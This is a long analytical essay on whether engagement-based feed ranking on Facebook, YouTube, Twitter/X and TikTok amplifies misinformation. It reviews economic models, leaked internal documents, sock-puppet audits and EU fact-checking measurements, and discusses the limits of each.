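The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, so η is the weight that the platform gives to likes and shares. After many rounds, clicks on items with estimate y are roughly proportional to

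(1 + η μ_H(y)) f(y)

Here f(y) describes how common such items are, and μ_H(y) is how often people who click on them go on to highlight them. When η is zero, most clicks go to items near the truth, because most items are there. As η grows, the μ_H term dominates. That term has two peaks, one on each side of the truth, because moderates are numerous but rarely highlight. Germano and colleagues call the result "crowding out the truth". In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increases the average clicked item's distance from the truth from 2.4 units to 3.6. Engagement also rises, so a platform that seeks only to maximize engagement will choose a high η.

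The result depends heavily on who is assumed to highlight. If everyone is equally likely to be active, raising η pulls clicks toward the truth, reducing the average distance from 2.4 to 1.7. For political news, though, it is plausible that people with strong views highlight more. Germano and colleagues cite data on 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with strong views did a disproportionate amount of the hard-news sharing. Sports and entertainment showed no such pattern, so the same weight on shares might be harmless there.

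"Misinformation" in this model means distance from the truth, which lies in the middle of public opinion. The model doesn't account for accurate items that most people find extreme, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth is far from the dividing line. The model also has no fabrications, and its pool of items is fixed, so publishers can't respond to incentives. It therefore describes the fast loop between users and the ranking. But a publisher who wanted clicks would have good reason to move toward one of the humps. If many did, f(y) would shift outward, and the ranking would multiply the new supply by the same factor again.

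Germano and colleagues propose an engagement tax, a charge τ that the platform pays on every highlight. The platform would then maximize ENG(η) − τH(η), where ENG is the total number of clicks and highlights and H is the number of highlights. They conclude that the platform's preferred η falls as the tax rises. But in their model each person clicks on exactly one item, so the number of clicks is fixed and the objective reduces to a constant plus (1 − τ)H(η). A tax below 1 therefore leaves the preferred η unchanged, and a tax above 1 reduces it to zero.

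A gradual response requires some cost that the basic model leaves out. Li and Gao mention advertiser pressure, regulation and the loss of users' trust, all of which make inaccurate content expensive for a platform. The tax would also apply to likes for accurate posts. Germano and colleagues suggest limiting it to subjects such as politics and health, where the damage is likely to be greatest.

For evidence they turn to Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to comments and shares and which they treat as a rise in η. They used 26,558 responses to Italian polls to compare people who formed political opinions via the internet with people who did not. After the change, the share placing themselves outside the moderate center rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users, against an average of 36% beforehand. In American surveys they compared Facebook users with users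 of other platforms. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points more among Facebook users with the strictest controls, against 19% beforehand. Hostility between supporters of different parties also rose in Italy, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the table in the 2025 working paper. (The text there gives 0.9, apparently a slip.)

These effects are sizable, but the Italian poll had no questions about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The shift toward the extremes became significant only from the third month after the change, around or after the vote. The estimates grew when January to March were left out, which is evidence against campaigning as the explanation but does not rule out the election's aftermath. More importantly for this subject, the surveys measured political positions and hostility, but not whether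 people saw or believed more falsehoods or whether publishers changed what they posted.

### Publishers who blamed the ranking

Documents leaked from Facebook give more direct evidence about publishers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, describes an email that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, sent to a senior Facebook official in the fall of 2018 to complain about that year's ranking change. Peretti pointed to a BuzzFeed list that made fun of things white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said that articles on self-care and animals were struggling while junk science, disturbing news and gross images did well, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

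BuzzFeed was not a neutral source, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. People have also long enjoyed arguments about race, so the post's numbers alone could reflect readers' taste rather than the ranking. The email is useful because a publisher with detailed data on its own posts connected the pressure to a particular change in the ranking. It is evidence of an incentive, but it does not establish that BuzzFeed acted on it.

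The best example of a publisher changing its posts to suit the ranking is a political party. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, which the team said was "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". As the selection argument predicts, the same publisher's output changed after the ranking did. However, this is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its attacks on opponents. In Spain, parties told the researchers that harsh attacks drew the most engagement and that "you use what works", but that would be equally true if voters simply liked attacks. Neither account concerns false posts, since an attack can be accurate.

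Publishers adapt to what they think the ranking rewards, and they may be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, cites earlier research in which some creators thought that recommendation algorithms favored provocative material and adjusted their work to match. Some also suspected that toxic comments help a post. If enough creators believe that provocation is rewarded, they will produce more of it even on a platform that has stopped rewarding it, so a platform that improves its ranking may also have to persuade creators that the ranking has changed.

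People who post for fun can learn in a similar way. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that likes and other social rewards can turn sharing interesting posts into a habit, whether or not the posts are accurate. So part of the change in what gets posted may come from ordinary users who have no strategy.

### Building an audience before posting falsehoods

A page with a large audience can spread a fabricated post widely even if the post would not rank highly on its own. In May 2019, a video slowed to 75% of its original speed made Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk. It received more than 3 million views on one Facebook page alone. According to Time, Facebook employees found that the page had built its following by copying posts that had already gone viral elsewhere, a tactic they called "manufactured virality". Once such pages had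 an audience, they often switched to misinformation or financial scams.

Pages of this kind accounted for 64% of misinformation views on Facebook pages, but only 19% of all page views. A view on one of them was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be of misinformation as a view on another page. The tactic is a good warning sign that a platform can use before anybody has checked a claim. In April 2020 a Facebook team proposed ranking these pages lower in the feed, but gave the work a lower priority after feedback from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Facebook told Time that early results had not shown a significant impact and that researchers were free to continue.

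Copying works partly because a post that amused a million people will probably amuse a million more. But those earlier successes happened in ranked feeds, so a publisher who copies them also selects for whatever the ranking favored, without needing to understand it. The figures cannot separate these two influences, but they do show publishers exploiting engagement as a signal, because the ranker scores a copied post on predicted reactions regardless of who made the original.

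An internal report from October 2019 by Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, describes the same tactic on a much larger scale. It covers troll farms, organized groups that post provocative material across networks of pages, in this case mostly from Kosovo and Macedonia. MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook* reports the pages' total reach. They included all 15 of the largest pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the 15 largest aimed at Black Americans, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). Computer scientist Filippo Menczer explains in The Conversation's *Facebook’s algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* that troll farms copy posts with high engagement and present them as their own.

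Three quarters of the people reached had never followed any of the pages. Allen blamed the platform, writing that Facebook, not its users, was "choosing to give [these troll farms] an enormous reach". The 75% figure is stronger evidence about distribution than the follower counts, because the people it counts had not asked for the posts. But users can also see a page's post because a friend commented on it or shared it, as Sydney Business Insights notes. Some of that exposure would remain in a chronological feed that included friends' shares, so the 75% does not measure amplification. The 140 million figure counts people the pages reached, and much of what they saw may have been harmless copied material. Facebook said it had already been investigating the networks and had since taken aggressive enforcement action.

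Allen recommended borrowing from Google's search engine, which judges a page partly by whether other good pages link to it. Such links are a harder proxy to fake than engagement, because a troll farm can copy a popular joke in seconds but would struggle to get respected sites to link to its pages.

With image generators, publishers no longer even need to copy. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than a hundred Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The owners mostly seemed to want money or attention and to have little interest in politics. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended unlabeled images to people who didn't follow the pages and didn't realize the images were synthetic. This shows that the ranking helped the pages grow, but not that the owners chose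 their subjects to suit it, because people who mistake a generated picture for a real one may like it in any feed.

*After One-Click Video* (2026) considers what happens when such production becomes very cheap. Video platforms often show a new item to a small trial audience and promote it if the early numbers are good. The trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds, but not the substance. The paper's toy model assumes that the total budget for trial viewing is fixed and that all the added mass-produced videos barely pass the trial. Once new content grows threefold, good content makes up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't describe an actual platform, but the same mechanism can operate wherever publishers can cheaply satisfy an early metric.

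### Payments as a second incentive

*After One-Click Video* points out that some producers make videos only for traffic and a share of the revenue. Platforms also often subsidize new content according to its quantity or its metrics. Payment and ranking usually encourage the same behavior, because more exposure brings more money, but they are separate incentives. The ranking determines how many people see a post, while payment determines how much the publisher earns from each view. A subsidy for quantity rewards publishers for posting more even if most of their posts rank badly, and generated content lowers the cost of producing those posts.

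Money can also come from outside the platform. Allen told Time that the teenagers in Macedonia targeted partisan Americans in 2016 because it was lucrative. A chronological feed would not have removed that motive, though it might have made the audience harder to reach.

A publisher who moves toward fabrication after a ranking change may be responding to a new payment scheme introduced around the same time, which complicates any test of the selection argument. A platform could separate the two effects by withholding payment for flagged posts while leaving their place in the feed unchanged. Germano and colleagues suggest a similar policy, limiting advertising income from highly viral content. If publishers stopped fabricating once the payments ended, their earlier fabrications would be weaker evidence about the ranking than they had seemed.

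## What sock-puppet audits find

Outsiders can use sock puppets, software-run accounts that imitate users and record their feeds, to find out what a person sees on opening the app. Publishers' complaints and models of publishers' incentives give little idea of this.

Researchers start an audit by creating accounts and hiding that one team controls them all, for instance by giving each account its own phone or internet address. They then train each account to fit a persona. It might follow politicians and their allies for two months, or watch 400 Republican videos in a day, so that the ranker has a history to learn from. Software opens the feed at intervals and records every post that loads. People or language models label those posts as false, toxic, pro-Republican and so on. Finally, the researchers compare the results with a baseline, such as a chronological feed.

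An amplification ratio expresses that comparison as one number. It divides the share of posts with a given label in the ranked feed by the share in the baseline feed:

A = r_ranked / r_baseline

If 6 of 200 posts in the ranked feed are false and 4 of 200 in the chronological feed, the rates are 3% and 2%. The difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is 1.5, which researchers often write as +50%. With numbers this small, a change of one or two posts can shift the ratio considerably. One fewer false post in the ranked feed and one more in the chronological feed would bring it down to 1.

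The ratio measures what changes for a user who switches from one feed to the other. Unlike a chronological feed, a ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a ratio above 1 could come from the scoring rule, the wider pool of posts, or both.

A puppet also has no tastes of its own. If it plays every recommended video and ends up among conspiracy theories, a real person might have clicked away long before. A real person whose history is full of conspiracy theories may have gone looking for them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the influence of the recommender from that of the user in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They had several bots watch the first part of the same real user's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the rest of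 that history, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first suggestion in the sidebar. Because the bots started with the same history, any later difference in what they watched came from following the recommender instead of the person's own choices.

### False claims on YouTube

In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2023), Srba and colleagues had sock puppets watch videos promoting conspiracy theories, on subjects such as vaccines and the September 11 attacks, and then videos debunking them. The team recorded 17,405 different videos from search results, the home page and the recommendations beside each video. They labeled 2,914 by hand and trained a classifier, with an accuracy of 0.82, to label the rest.

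Watching the conspiracy videos increased recommended misinformation on some topics but not others. Where it increased, watching the debunking videos reversed the effect, often quickly. Srba and colleagues also found no significant fall in the overall amount of recommended misinformation since an earlier audit. Because these puppets had signaled an interest in conspiracy theories, the audit is evidence that YouTube recommended more misinformation to viewers who watched it and less once they watched debunking videos. It is much weaker evidence that YouTube promoted misinformation to viewers who had shown no interest in it.

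Google, which owns YouTube, also collects data from the many news sites that use its services. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested whether what a viewer reads on those sites affects YouTube's recommendations. Each puppet watched one sports video on YouTube, then returned to the home page every day for five days. Some puppets read 20 news articles a day that fact-checkers had tagged as misinformation, others read 20 a day with a given political slant, and the rest read none. The team ran the puppets in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and in Brave, which blocks it.

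In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 in cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. There was no such increase in Brave. The result is preliminary and comes from 100 puppets. A video that debunks a claim also resembles it, so higher similarity need not mean more misinformation. Comparing browsers is still a good design, because it changes what Google can learn about a user without changing what the user reads.

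### Rumors and unreliable links on Twitter

The best evidence about falsehood in a ranked feed comes from a study of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter’s Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day, each account followed six more people, chosen from Twitter's suggestions and people reposted by accounts it already followed. Twitter restricted two accounts. Of the other 18, five ended up with left-leaning networks, five with right-leaning ones and eight with a mixture. From November 2 to 25, software logged in to each account twice a day and saved the first 50 posts from the ranked feed and the first 50 from the chronological feed, collecting 90,544 posts in total.

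To find false claims, Duskin and colleagues matched these posts against a collection covering 135 election rumors, such as the rumor that using a Sharpie would invalidate a ballot. The right-leaning accounts met at least one rumor in 14.2% of chronological sessions and 28.3% of ranked ones. That is 34 and 68 sessions out of 240, a ratio of 2.0. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.0% for the mixed accounts and fell from 2.5% to 0.4% for the left-leaning ones, but neither change was statistically significant. (Duskin and colleagues list the mixed accounts among those affected when they introduce their findings, which their own tests do not support.)

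The ranked feed showed one group of accounts false or unsupported claims twice as often as the chronological feed did. This is direct evidence of amplification, but it comes from five accounts in a single month. The collection also labels posts by the rumor they concern and doesn't judge each post separately, so it may include some that doubted the rumor. Whom the accounts followed mattered more than which feed they used. Even in the chronological feed, right-leaning accounts saw rumors nearly six times as often as left-leaning ones.

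Duskin and colleagues then looked at links to low-quality sites, and the result changed completely.

| Accounts | Low-quality links as a share of all posts, chronological → ranked | Low-quality links as a share of all links, chronological → ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.7% → 0.1% | 3.8% → 9.0% |
| Mixed | 2.5% → 1.3% | 11.0% → 20.0% |
| Right-leaning | 5.8% → 0.7% | 31.5% → 29.3% |

The ranked feed reduced the share of posts with low-quality links for every group of accounts, and by almost 90% for the right-leaning accounts, which saw twice as many rumors. But the share of links that were low-quality rose for the left-leaning and mixed accounts and did not change significantly for the right-leaning ones. The two measures differ because the ranked feed contained few links of any kind. For the right-leaning accounts, links fell from about 19% of posts to 2%.

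The share of posts that link to unreliable sites is the better measure of what a user sees, and by that measure the ranked feed was an improvement. But the share of links that lead to unreliable sites shows that the improvement didn't come from better links. For mixed accounts, the remaining links were almost twice as likely to lead to an unreliable site. The increase for left-leaning accounts is based on only 14 low-quality links. A platform that suppresses links will do well in any study that counts unreliable links per post, even if it spreads the same claims as plain text or screenshots. Duskin and colleagues make this criticism of earlier studies that used real users' feeds.

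### Cancer searches and the TikTok feed

TikTok's search function also ranks videos, but there the user has typed a request. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used 30 new accounts to search for breast cancer information in May 2026. A language model wrote 84 queries based on how patients phrase things on a Reddit forum. Some queries were clinical ("core needle biopsy breast"), some asked for other patients' stories, and a third set looked for alternative medicine or expressed distrust of doctors ("refused chemo breast cancer"). Another model labeled the 9,020 results using a screenshot of each video, and classified 7,199 as being about cancer.

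The model flagged possible misinformation in 54% of the cancer videos for the alternative-medicine queries, 6% to 7% for the clinical queries, and 3% to 4% for the patients' stories. For "natural ways to reduce breast lump", it flagged 87 of 94 videos. The rates were about the same for queries from someone who has noticed a lump as for those from someone deciding on treatment, although a mistake about treatment can be irreversible.

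These figures compare queries under one ranking, so they can't show how much the ranking contributed. Someone who searches for herbal remedies gets videos about herbal remedies, and Jamie and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap. The ranking may have had some effect in the alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, where the model flagged 64% of the results in the top five positions and 49% in positions 11 to 25. TikTok tended to place the misleading videos higher, though perhaps only because they matched the query more closely.

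Labeling error matters more for the low rates than for the high one. When Jamie and colleagues checked the model against 50 human labels, it had wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 videos that people considered free of misinformation, or about 10%. At that false-alarm rate, the model would report 10% misinformation in a set that contained none, which is more than it reported for the clinical queries. Because the check was small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%, and the clinical figure might be mostly real or entirely false alarms. The 54% figure is too high to be explained by false alarms alone, and correcting it for both false alarms and the 3 of 19 misleading videos that the model missed raises it to about 60%.

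Falsehood looked much rarer in TikTok's main feed during the 2024 US election. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared the transcripts of recommended videos with 20,950 headlines that fact-checkers had investigated as fake news. Fewer than 1% of the videos on either political side closely resembled one. The check was exploratory and probably missed many false claims, because only 23% of the videos had an English transcript and a false claim in casual speech may not sound much like a headline. There was also no baseline, so the figure can't show whether TikTok amplified such videos.

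### Audits of political lean and toxicity

The largest audits measure which party a post favors, or whether it is toxic or hostile, rather than whether it is false. They are still evidence about what engagement ranking does, and several have far larger samples than the audits of false claims.

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 puppets. Each watched videos with a particular political slant and then followed a trail of recommendations. YouTube recommended videos that matched the puppet's politics, and for right-leaning puppets the match grew closer along the trail. But the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, including conspiracy and QAnon channels, grew along the trail but never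 exceeded 2.5%. Because the trails were long, about 36% of the puppets still encountered at least one such recommendation.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a more favorable view of YouTube using paired bots. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that kept to a real person's choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped favoring partisan ones after about 30 videos, while the home page adjusted more slowly. The two findings are compatible, because a recommender can offer partisans mostly videos they agree with and still offer fewer than they would have picked themselves.

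TikTok leaves users less choice, because the next video simply plays. In the final version of the TikTok election study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues report 323 experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks. Each partisan puppet spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's side and then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican puppets received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic puppets did from theirs. Democratic puppets received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. (These appear to be percentage points. According to the team's blog post, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic puppets saw, while anti-Republican videos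 made up 5.8% for Republican puppets.)

The team also tested whether Republican videos were simply more popular. They drew random samples that favored videos with more likes, views or shares, or from accounts with more followers, and tried 48 versions of this rule. None produced a feed as Republican as the real one, and most leaned Democratic. This is good evidence that popularity alone doesn't explain the result. Engagement ranking could still be the cause, because a ranker predicts each viewer's reactions and can use viewing time, which TikTok doesn't publish for individual videos. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that a hidden measure would have to favor Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, plays and shares do together. They think this is unlikely, but the multiple is large partly because those public measures favored Republican videos so little.

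Part of the skew could also come from how the puppets were trained. The Republican channels they watched were more often run by independent creators and the Democratic ones by officeholders, so TikTok may have inferred different kinds of preferences from each. The same team had earlier found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's political recommendations, so recommenders do not always favor the right.

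Duskin and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed shifted the average author slightly to the right, by 0.12 on a scale from -1 to 1. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one shifted the average by 1.54. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara found a similar rightward lean on X in 2024 for accounts that followed nobody.

### Language models as puppets

A scripted sock puppet likes or skips posts according to a rule. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts on X. For every post, GPT-4o read the text and decided, as that persona, whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts browsed both of X's feeds from November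 5 to 28, 2024, and recorded more than 200,000 post views.

| Label | Share of posts in the chronological feed | Relative change in the ranked feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +9% to +20% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | -6% | -15% to +2% |
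| Author with a large following | 64.5% | +3% | -6% to +17% |

Toxicity increased the most in relative terms, but only from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. Toxic posts rose by 80% for the left-leaning personas and did not change significantly for the right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts rose by similar amounts for both groups, which is hard to explain if X was only giving people more of what they liked. X might have favored right-leaning posts directly, or those posts might have been drawing more reactions from everyone in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, but the audit can't show which.

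The design also allowed a test of how X responds to the profile itself. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile and the others displayed a different age, gender or location. The instructions to the language model stayed the same, so any difference in the feeds would come from X's response to the profile. The average effects were close to zero. Two of 18 were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they pointed in different directions. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to age or gender depends on the rest of the user's behavior, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

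Language models make the accounts' behavior more varied, though less than the number of accounts suggests. All 80 accounts for a persona shared one set of instructions, so the audit's 1,120 accounts represent only 14 kinds of user. Nobody checked whether those users behave like the people they represent. The instructions also encouraged the model to react to at least one post in five, which is probably more than most people do. A bias in how GPT-4o plays a persona should cancel out when two accounts differ only in their stated age, but it doesn't in the table above, because the model's likes would have shaped the ranked feed.

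### Short lives, old rankers and different baselines

The other audits use simpler puppets and have a more basic problem. An engagement ranker learns from reactions, and Duskin and colleagues' accounts never reacted to anything. The team chose this partly to avoid spreading election rumors themselves. Their result therefore describes what Twitter showed accounts when it had only their follow lists to rank by. Real users who enjoyed the rumors might have been shown many more, and those who ignored them might have been shown fewer. At the other extreme, a puppet that plays every recommendation can exaggerate how far the recommendations would lead a real person.

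Sock-puppet accounts are also short-lived. Each TikTok account lasted a week, and Morosini and colleagues' accounts were new to X and operated for 24 days. A platform has little data on a new account, so it presumably relies more on general popularity and less on personal history. Effects that take months to build up would not appear. Many puppets also fail early. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 experiments and lost or excluded 244 of them, some because TikTok had detected the bots and others because internet connections failed. Better detection ended the study on November 11, 2024. If a platform changes a suspected bot's feed before shutting the account down, the surviving records could be wrong too, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

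A platform may replace its ranking system before an audit of that system is published. Duskin and colleagues collected their data four months before Twitter first published its code, and Morosini and colleagues collected theirs more than a year before X published the transformer-based ranker. We therefore cannot tell from their results how the weights that X published in August 2026 affect the ranking of rumors or toxic posts.

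Readers also can't compare platforms by their percentages, because the baselines differ. The figures for X, including the 23% increase, compare two feeds of the same account. The TikTok election figures, including the 11.5-point gap, compare Republican puppets with Democratic ones. The cancer figures compare one search with another, and the figures from paired YouTube bots compare a recommender with a person's own choices.

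The chronological baseline is itself biased toward accounts that post often, so a partisan site that publishes links all day can fill it even if nobody reacts to them. This may help explain why right-leaning accounts saw a low-quality link in 92.5% of their chronological sessions on Twitter. A ranked feed can look good compared with this baseline and still be worse than a feed that limits how often each account appears.

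Finally, an audit counts posts per puppet, and nobody knows how many real users resemble each puppet. The doubling of rumors for the five right-leaning Twitter accounts affected a large part of the electorate if those accounts were typical of millions of people, but only a tiny part if they were typical of a few thousand. Estimating how many people saw a false story requires data from real users.

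## What platform data and outside measurement show

Outsiders who want to know how many real people saw a false story depend on the numbers a platform displays or shares with them. Interaction counts are the easiest to get, because most platforms show likes, comments and shares to everyone. Impression counts, which record how often a post appeared on somebody's screen, are harder to get but better measure what people saw. Neither count records how a post reached its viewers.

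Platforms also publish reports on their own efforts against disinformation, but these are often too vague to use. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano et al., 2026) cites a finding that 68% of the actions in such reports came with no measure of their outcome.

### Data requests under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers who study risks to society. Paragraph 12 covers public data, and paragraph 4 covers data that platforms keep private. The European Commission decides which services count as very large, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's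 Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) explains that ChatGPT is listed as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

The most detailed record of how platforms respond to data requests comes from SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project run by the nonprofit Science Feedback with fact-checkers and university researchers. In December 2024 the team began asking six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one, according to Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). TikTok and YouTube let the team search posts by keyword through their research interfaces, which cannot produce a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the DSA's requirements, and had not answered an appeal by February 2026.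 For Facebook and Instagram, the team searched Meta's own content library, whose downloads leave out most small accounts.

In January 2026 the team also asked all six platforms for private data on how much money particular accounts earned, but none had replied by March. The team instead relied on public signs of revenue, such as ads playing on a channel's videos. It estimated that YouTube shared advertising revenue with 81% of eligible channels that repeatedly posted misinformation and 90% of eligible credible channels.

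The Commission has fined X €120 million for breaching the EU's transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is backing Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the law.

### How much misinformation people see

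SIMODS has published two waves of measurements, one from March and April 2025 and one from October 2025. Both cover six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For the second wave, the team searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The rest were either ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam". The searches returned 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

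A language model filtered out irrelevant posts, and the team then drew about 500 posts per platform and country. Each post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. The sample therefore approximates what people saw, rather than what people posted. Professional fact-checkers labeled every post. A second fact-checker independently labeled a fifth of them and agreed with the first 85% of the time. The team calculated prevalence as

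P = N_false / (N_false + N_credible + N_unverifiable)

where unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The table includes first-wave figures from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

| Platform | Prevalence, March–April 2025 | Prevalence, October 2025 (95% interval) | Share of October misinformation with AI-generated images or video |
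|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 11% | 11% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% (0.5–1.5) | none found |

The one-quarter figure for TikTok covers five contentious subjects and leaves out entertainment, sport and everything else the fact-checkers labeled irrelevant, so it does not measure how much of what people watch there is false. The choice of keywords also pushes the figure up, because the team dropped any ambiguous or misleading keyword whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation.

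The figures also depend on the formula, which excludes abusive posts and "borderline" ones that support a misleading narrative without stating a falsehood. Adding these posts to the denominator lowers TikTok's figure from 25% to about 19%, but counting them as problematic too raises it to 43%.

Differences in prevalence between platforms are more informative than the levels, since the keywords were the same everywhere. But the averages include countries with very different levels. On TikTok, prevalence was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

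The increases on TikTok and YouTube warrant more caution. In the second wave, the team supplemented its earlier search methods with the platforms' research interfaces on these two platforms only, so part of the change could come from finding different posts. The published intervals account for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords. When Amarasinghe and colleagues resampled the keywords from the first wave, the intervals widened.

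The closest measure of fabricated content in SIMODS is its count of AI-generated posts. One YouTube channel posted only videos of a fictitious doctor, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", with a white coat and fake diplomas. In one video with 61,700 views, the avatar claimed that honey raises testosterone. Health accounted for more than half of the AI-generated misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube. The true shares are probably higher than those in the table, because the fact-checkers judged by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text.

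Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback's labeling rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube make sense as shares of the total across platforms, because an overall rate cannot be higher than every platform's own rate. The figures fit 18 labeled posts out of 109, with 15 on TikTok, 2 on Facebook and 1 on YouTube.

None of these figures measures amplification, because there is no second feed to compare them with. TikTok's users might see just as much health misinformation in a chronological feed.

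### The misinformation premium

Another SIMODS measure, the misinformation premium, seems to bear more directly on ranking. It is the ratio of interactions per post per 1,000 followers for low-credibility accounts to the same figure for high-credibility accounts. An account counts as low-credibility if it published at least two false or misleading posts during the study or if fact-checkers already knew it as a frequent source of them. High-credibility accounts are mostly news organizations and scientific institutions. The main comparison leaves out politicians and parties.

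| Platform | Interactions, high-credibility | Interactions, low-credibility | Premium, second wave | Premium, first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 11 | 8.5 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 10 | 4 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 9 | 7 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 4 | similar |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 2 | similar |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1 | not significant |

(The averages imply slightly lower premiums for Facebook and Instagram, 7.7 and 3.1, and an appendix to the report gives YouTube's as 8.)

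The premium on X rose from 4 to 10, but this may not mean that X changed. The team drew up a new list of the 50 most-viewed accounts per language for the second wave, so the two premiums are based on partly different accounts. The team also used those accounts' posts from January 2026 because X's interface didn't let it go back far enough to collect their October posts. Among accounts that the team followed through both periods, engagement changed by statistically similar amounts in the two groups.

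Science Feedback calls the premium "an indicator of algorithmic amplification". It is a weak one, because a premium can arise on a platform with no ranking at all. Suppose that a newspaper and a page devoted to health rumors both post to a chronological feed, with these made-up numbers:

| | Newspaper | Rumor page |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Followers who see a post | 50,000 | 2,000 |
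| Others who see it through friends' reposts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of viewers who react | 1% | 2% |
| Interactions | 600 | 60 |
| Views per 1,000 followers | 60 | 300 |
| Interactions per 1,000 followers | 0.6 | 6 |

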